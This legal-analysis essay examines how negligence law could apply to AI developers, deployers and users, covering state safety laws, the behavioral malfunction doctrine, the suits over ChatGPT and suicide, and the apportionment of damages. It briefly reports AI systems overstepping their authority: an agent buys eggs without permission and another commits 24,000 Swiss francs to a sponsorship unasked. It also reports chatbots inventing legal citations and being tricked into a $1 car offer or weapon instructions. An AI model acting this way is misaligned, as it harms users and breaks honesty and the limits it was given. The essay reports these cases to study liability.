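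There is much less agreement about how to make a general-purpose model safe, and AI engineers have no licensing body to set a standard. Sharma's proposal depends on creating the profession first, because courts that adopted the professional standard before such a body existed would have to derive it from the companies' own practices. That would make custom close to a complete defence, and under that rule the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* would probably have won.

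### Safety frameworks and state laws

New state laws are making the companies' practices easier to compare. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish frameworks describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027. An Illinois law takes effect the same month and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

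An injured person could use this material to help prove breach. If a developer's framework called for a test and the developer skipped it, the jury could infer that the developer had thought the test necessary. Another company's framework could show that a better precaution was practical. An incident report could prove that the developer knew of a danger, and an audit would provide evidence from someone outside the company.

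Geistfeld thinks disclosure could encourage a "race to the top". He told Consumer Finance Monitor that outsiders usually learn what happens inside a company only through litigation, whereas public disclosure would reveal that different labs were trying different safety measures. Courts could then build that knowledge into the liability rules, though he didn't explain how. A company that publishes demanding commitments gives plaintiffs more to use against it than one that publishes vague commitments, so courts would encourage better practice only if they gave developers substantial credit for keeping demanding commitments and little or none for keeping vague ones.

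Breaking a safety law can be strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, but only if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Violating it would therefore seldom be such strong evidence in a lawsuit over one person's death. California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for handling talk of suicide, fits the chatbot cases now before the courts much better.

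Courts usually treat compliance with a statute as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless the legislature has said otherwise. This matters especially for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require developers to disclose their precautions and leave the choice of precautions to them. A developer could honestly publish a weak framework, follow it and still be careless.

### The incentive not to investigate

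Lawsuits may also discourage developers from learning about dangers. Ramakrishnan points out that a company can present careful testing as proof of reasonable care, but the test results may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. Results showing that the company knew of the risk also expose it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar worries, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers face much weaker regulation, and society depends heavily on them to discover what their models can do.

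Strict liability would still give developers a reason to avoid creating evidence that could prove causation or support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company choosing between running a model on its own servers, where it can log how people use it, and letting anyone download the model. If criminals use a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, victims will find it harder to prove which model the criminals used. The company therefore has a reason to choose the riskier option of allowing downloads under both strict liability and negligence. Under negligence, however, a jury might find that choice careless, which gives the company a reason to avoid it.

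Negligence law also partly addresses this problem, since failing to test can itself be a breach. But a plaintiff must then show what the missing test would have revealed. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can solve the problem by changing liability rules. He wants regulation that gives government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure developers investigate their models properly.

Michael Celone and five co-authors propose changes that companies could make now, in an abstract posted by Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). Drawing on aviation and healthcare, they would separate three activities:

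- automatic recording of what the system did
- investigation and assessment of liability under the direction of lawyers
- conversion of safety findings into instructions for engineers

The company would set a threshold in advance, based on its past incidents, for when an incident goes to the lawyers. Legal privilege may protect the lawyers' work from disclosure. The paper also recommends a law shielding companies from liability or enforcement related to reporting safety incidents.

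The proposal would let engineers learn from an incident without producing evidence for the plaintiff. But the privileged investigation may contain the best explanation of what went wrong, and the victim might never see it. A narrow privilege would reduce this problem by keeping the report itself out of court while leaving the underlying logs available. American evidence law already makes a similar compromise for repairs. A plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent.

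### Comparing an agent with a careful human

An injured person who can't obtain or understand a developer's records may still be able to show what the AI system did. Geistfeld suggested to Consumer Finance Monitor that courts could sometimes judge that behaviour directly when an agent deals with people online and mainly replaces human labour, such as by carrying out financial transactions. People need to predict how the other party will behave, so it's plausible to expect such an agent to act as a reasonable human would. A court could then judge the agent by that standard, just as it judges a person's conduct without examining their brain.

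Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to take repeat prescriptions by telephone. The agent mishears the name of a drug, doesn't check it with the patient and orders the wrong one. A careful human clerk would have read the name back. The patient could prove without an expert on neural networks that the agent fell short of human care.

Ramakrishnan uses the term "baseline problem" for the serious difficulties he sees in comparisons of this kind. He mainly objects to the idea that a model is negligent if it makes more errors than some comparable group. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, its error rate will match theirs, so the model can never count as negligent under this test, however many mistakes it makes.

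Sometimes an AI system has no comparable group. If a general-purpose assistant that runs a smart home malfunctions and burns the house down, it can't be compared with a human doing the same job, because no human does that whole job. Comparing it with other AI systems raises further questions, such as whether they must share its architecture, computing power or additional software.

Circularity is less of a problem for Geistfeld's suggestion, because reasonable care is a standard of what people ought to do. A court could find that a careful doctor would have questioned the model even if most doctors did not. The lack of a human equivalent is a more serious limit, though Geistfeld proposed the comparison only for agents that do human work.

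A greater difficulty is that the agent's conduct is separate from the developer's. Ramakrishnan describes a user who tricks a model into giving instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to need them for defence. The model may have checked the story as carefully as a reasonable person would, but the developer could still have been careless in failing to monitor such requests. In the pharmacy example, the developer may instead have tested the agent thoroughly and still missed the error. If the developer must pay anyway, it is liable without having been careless. Geistfeld did not say whether he would accept that result.

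### The behavioral malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's own solution, the behavioral malfunction doctrine, would let a plaintiff put the question of breach to a jury by showing that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could infer negligence from that behaviour without expert testimony or any evidence of what happened inside the company, but it could also decide that the developer took reasonable care.

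The doctrine extends *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He didn't have to show who had mishandled it, because barrels seldom fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. The Second Restatement links the inference to the defendant's exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Control is weak evidence of whether a developer was careless, so Ramakrishnan prefers the Third Restatement's version, which allows the inference when accidents of that type ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

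He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation, or behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model. Courts could also begin without a precise definition, as they did with "defect" in products liability. A chatbot encouraging a user to kill himself would be a malfunction under any sensible definition, while a medical chatbot making a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not be one.

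Ramakrishnan expects that most victims of such extreme behaviour could eventually find other evidence of negligence. He is concerned about the cost of finding it, which reduces the settlements they can obtain and may deter them from suing. Independent experts are also scarce. Many people who test frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access.

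One objection is that easier proof would leave the public knowing less, because plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a strong claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs will still look for evidence of serious misconduct, since it can lead to larger damages.

A more basic difficulty is that a popular model has so many conversations that even a careful developer's model will probably fail terribly in some of them. A jury can reliably infer carelessness from such a failure only if carelessness makes it much more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful developers' systems handle 90% of conversations. If carelessness makes a certain harmful reply 100 times as likely, about 92% of those replies come from careless developers' systems. If it only doubles the likelihood, about 18% do, and a jury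 that inferred carelessness from the reply alone would usually be wrong.

Nobody has measured that ratio for real systems. The inference is plausible for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager over many conversations, because the developer had repeated chances to detect the danger. It is weaker for an isolated factual error, which may occur even after good testing. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer the basic version of the doctrine over a stronger one that Ramakrishnan also discusses, under which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The stronger version would, however, give developers more reason to keep thorough safety records.

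### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the rulings so far

The doctrine could affect cases such as *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 for negligence and strict products liability, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

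As Ramakrishnan recounts it, the complaint alleges that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model involved, earlier than planned to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for testing.

OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. In its answer, OpenAI also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health.

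Under ordinary rules, the family needs evidence of a careless act, such as the allegedly rushed testing or the decision not to use the blocking technology. The weighing test is well suited to the allegation about blocking. If OpenAI already had the technology, adapting it might have cost little, but the jury would also have to consider people in distress who benefit from being able to talk.

Under the behavioral malfunction doctrine, proof that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide would be enough to send the question of breach to the jury, even if the allegations about the launch failed. OpenAI could still rely on its tests and the messages urging Raine to seek help. Those messages might persuade a jury that the safeguards worked, or that the system had repeatedly detected the danger and OpenAI should have designed it to end or escalate the conversation. The family would still have to prove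 causation, which OpenAI disputes.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI or any other developer of a general-purpose chatbot breached its duty of care. In January, the Superior Court of California (2026) held a hearing on whether to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*. The court coordinated 12 wrongful death suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By late July there were about two dozen suits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other harm. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years.

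A Florida case may produce an earlier ruling, but probably not one on breach. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If the judge agrees, the case will end before anyone decides whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

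## Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so the families suing it rarely have to work out which company made the mistake. Many other AI systems involve several companies. For example, a developer might train a foundation model, a software firm might fine-tune it for medical use by training it further on specialised data, and a clinic chain might offer it to patients. If the system gives dangerous advice, a court has to decide what each company should have done, whether its failure helped cause the injury, and how much it should pay.

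### The system stack

Products liability developed around a simple chain in which a supplier sells a part to a manufacturer, who assembles the product and sends it through warehouses to a shop. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that AI is much more layered. Engineers describe a system stack, with the base model at the bottom and guardrails and other software on top. A car part leaves its supplier permanently, but a base model keeps running inside every service built on it, often on the developer's own computers. A company's place in the chain of sale is therefore a poor guide to what it can still fix.

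Geistfeld would instead tie each company's obligations to what its layer can control. Only the developer chooses the data for the base model, and companies at higher layers can't undo a bad choice. A firm that fine-tunes the model must take care in choosing the data it adds. If a developer only builds the model and other companies offer it to the public, those companies are the ones that can monitor it. Geistfeld warns against discussing a duty to monitor or to select data without saying which layer it belongs to. He mentions safeguards without assigning them in detail, but they could be divided by the same rule.

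| Layer | Example of a precaution | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model training data | Include scans from all kinds of patients | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | Check the specialised data for errors and retest the model | The firm that fine-tunes it |
| Safeguards | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests; filter its answers | The developer for trained refusals; the deployer for filters it adds |
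| Monitoring in use | Look for signs of misuse or distress and suspend accounts | The firm that runs the service |

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how, in 2023, users got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to offer them a $70,000 car for $1. The chatbot was ChatGPT with minimal adaptation to selling cars. The base model need not have been at fault, since the missing restrictions belonged to the application built on it.

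The drafters are leaving users' liability to a second round, so the boundary between users and providers could be hard to apply to a hospital, which uses a diagnostic model on its patients but might also count as the deployer.

### When another firm changes the model

Ramakrishnan describes a university that takes a copy of a developer's newest model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, causing a patient to receive a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to suspect the university of carelessness. Geistfeld's rule leads to the same result, because the university controlled the fine-tuning. But if the developer knew that the base model was unreliable on medical questions and did not disclose this, both could be negligent, because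 the developer controlled that information.

Ramakrishnan supports limits on the developer's liability by comparing the developer to the maker of a sound component. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), a sailor had died of a cancer linked to asbestos in materials that other companies made for use with valves and pumps on a Navy ship. The California Supreme Court rejected the claims against the valve and pump makers, in negligence as well as strict liability. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown dangers of every product that someone might combine with theirs. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably even stronger for foundation models, given their range of uses.

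The comparison fails if the base model is the source of the danger. The valves did not contain the asbestos that harmed the sailor, but a fine-tuned medical assistant may recommend a fatal dose because of something the base model learned in its original training. If the developer has kept the base model, an expert could ask it the same question to see whether the error was already there.

The comparison also fails if the developer keeps control after the sale. A valve maker can't adjust its valves on a ship at sea, but many AI developers keep the model on their own servers and let customers fine-tune it remotely, so they can look for dangerous modifications and cut off access.

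Other developers hand over a model and can't see how the customer uses it. Ramakrishnan cites a news report that OpenAI representatives carried the weights of its o3 model (the numbers that make up the model) to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory installed the model on a classified network, where OpenAI presumably can't read the conversations. Under Geistfeld's rule, monitoring is then the customer's job. But a developer still chooses its customers and its terms of sale, and it could require customers to monitor the system, report accidents and install corrected versions. If courts ignored those choices, developers could escape the duty to monitor by arranging not to see how their models are used.

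The problem is greater when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A person with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, as researchers cheaply did with one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Ramakrishnan notes that no attempt to build safeguards that survive such tampering has yet succeeded. The developer also cannot recall the downloaded copies or correct flaws in them that it discovers later.

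The developer had complete control of the model before release and could foresee that someone would remove the safeguards, so a court should not excuse it just because it had no control at the time of the injury. The jury should ask whether it was reasonable to release the model, assuming the safeguards would be removed. A careful developer could test a version without them, or first give the model to people who protect critical infrastructure. The jury should also count the benefits of open release, which lets independent researchers study the weights and may reduce the market power of the largest companies. The release would be easy to defend if criminals could already download equally capable models, but very hard if the model gave them new help in making a pathogen.

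People who build on a free model also need some protection. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads one and uses it in a small online application, which gives a suicidal user information about tall buildings nearby. Products liability normally reaches every business in a defective product's chain of distribution. If courts extended it to non-commercial releases, the hobbyist could also be liable unless the courts made an exception. In negligence, the jury would instead consider what care a hobbyist could reasonably take.

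### Data suppliers, testers and cloud providers

Geistfeld did not discuss the liability of companies that supply training data, test models or rent out computing power, but his rule gives a rough guide. For example, a company that sells labelled X-rays can check the labels, while the developer can better judge whether the X-rays represent the patients its model will serve.

An outside tester controls the security of its copy of the model and the quality of its report. Courts have sometimes held certifiers responsible for approving products carelessly. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, and a California appeals court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation. An AI tester usually has less influence over the public than a magazine that grants such a seal, because the developer decides what the tester may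 examine and whether to release the model.

A cloud provider that only rents out chips has little control over what a model tells people, but some providers work closely with developers. *First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board and knew that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. If that is true, Microsoft had some control over the release, and its duty of care should reflect that control.

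Courts or legislatures could further protect some of these companies by making them liable only for gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. The case for this protection is strongest for testers, because independent experts are already scarce and the threat of lawsuits could drive more of them away. The case is weak for a cloud provider that helps decide when to release a model.

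Protecting every layer of the supply chain from ordinary negligence claims would leave many victims without compensation. Haykel points out that agents can cause harm even when nobody was grossly negligent. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. If only testers and minor suppliers were protected, an injured person could still sue the developer or deployer for ordinary negligence.

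### Proving which failure caused the harm

An injured person must prove that each company's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. Weil argues that developers should face strict liability because the link between carelessness and injury is so hard to prove with opaque models.

Geistfeld compares the problem to medical malpractice, as well as to drugs and toxic chemicals. A doctor who delays chemotherapy may reduce a patient's chance of survival by 30%, but if the patient dies, nobody can tell whether prompt treatment would have saved them.

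Ramakrishnan is fairly confident that courts can cope, because they have often relaxed the standard of proof when the usual standard would defeat a whole category of plausible claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after government medical staff carelessly told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it.

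In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw how it happened, and California's highest court required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would also have been a witness. The same reasoning could apply to a deployer that fails to monitor or record conversations, since its carelessness may also leave no evidence of what monitoring would have achieved.

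Relaxing the proof of causation can make a company pay for more harm than its carelessness caused. In the earlier health assistant example, carelessness caused four in every ten overdoses, but if juries inferred causation in every case, the company would pay for all ten. If it instead paid each family 40% of its loss, the total would equal the harm caused by carelessness. Some states use a similar method for patients who lose a chance of recovery through medical malpractice. This approach requires a credible estimate of how much the missing test would have helped, which may be hard to obtain for a new model.

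Geistfeld rejects both a duty that nobody can enforce and "a free pass" for plaintiffs, but as of May 2026 the drafters had not worked out a rule between the two.

More than one company's failure can cause the same injury. If an overdose occurred only because the developer hadn't tested the model and the deployer's filter was also broken, care by either company would have prevented it, so both caused it. If either failure alone was enough to cause the injury, each company could argue that its own care would have made no difference. The Third Restatement treats each failure as a cause in that case, so neither company can use that argument to avoid liability.

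### Dividing the damages

A jury that finds several companies liable usually assigns each a percentage of responsibility. Suppose a patient suffers a $10 million loss. The jury assigns 30% to the developer, 50% to the firm that fine-tuned the model and 20% to the deployer, but the fine-tuning firm is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The patient collects $3 million from the developer and $2 million from the deployer, and bears the other $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $10 million from either solvent company, which can then seek contribution from the other. If the deployer pays everything and recovers only the developer's $3 million share, it pays a net $7 million even though it was only 20% at fault.

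Some states avoid that result by reallocating the insolvent firm's $5 million share to the solvent companies in proportion to their own percentages, a three-to-two ratio. The developer then pays $6 million in total, the deployer pays $4 million, and the patient receives the full $10 million.

States disagree about which system is best, and the ALI's 2000 Restatement on apportionment sets out several without choosing one. The choice is especially important for AI because small firms often build on the models of very large ones. Under several liability, a developer could leave risky uses to poorly funded customers and pay only for its own share of any harm. Joint and several liability gives the developer a reason to check that customers are competent and insured, but also a reason to stop supplying small customers. None of these systems makes a company pay if it was not at fault, so if only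 Ramakrishnan's university was careless and it could not pay, the patient would still recover nothing from the developer.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The rule applies to companies at every level of the supply chain, and to users, so none of them can avoid their share of responsibility by blaming the AI system itself.

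The law does not create strict liability. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants keep every other defence and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A fine-tuning firm can argue that the developer's bad data caused an accident. A developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's behaviour, though that argument may rely on much the same testimony as the forbidden defence.

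AB 316 may have a clearer effect on how juries divide damages. It allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity", and an AI agent is presumably neither. A jury therefore couldn't assign 40% of the blame to the agent and leave the victim to bear that share of the loss.

### Dividing blame between a person and an agent

AB 316 does not settle how to divide responsibility between the companies and the person who gave an agent its task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to do this by examining how the person and the agent interacted. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan together, Yao distinguishes three situations:

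- **Pure tool use:** the person controls each step, and the ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies.
- **Collaborative planning:** the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. Responsibility depends on who controlled the harmful step and what they could have checked.
- **Autonomous drift:** the agent pursues an aim the person never approved. The person is not liable, and the developer faces strict products liability.

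One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats this as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal the man had set. The man resembles someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent commit so much money without asking him. If he had knowingly given the agent broad authority to make contracts, he would share the blame.

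In another example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao thinks a developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if its system presents invented cases as real ones it has retrieved. If the system labels them as unverified and lawyers ignore the warning, the lawyers bear most of the responsibility.

A court would classify a harmful step using the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals. It would check whether the recorded steps connected the harm to the person's goal, whether the agent had permission, and whether it should have asked for confirmation. If the log is missing or incomplete, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against the company that controlled the logging. This would give companies a strong reason to keep good records, though the developer of a downloaded model may have no log.

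Yao's treatment of drift is less convincing. It relies on the rule that an employer is not liable for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", a major departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. That rule is a good reason to release the user, but it does not explain why the developer should be liable without proof of carelessness. Yao reaches that result through products liability, so the result depends on courts deciding that the agent is a product.

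The framework also gives little guidance on how to divide the companies' share among the developer, the fine-tuning firm and the deployer. Geistfeld's stack could fill that gap, since the log would identify the harmful step and the stack would show which company could have prevented it. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the categories against court decisions. The categories may be hardest to apply to companion chatbots, where a conversation can become dangerous so gradually that no single step marks where the agent began to drift.
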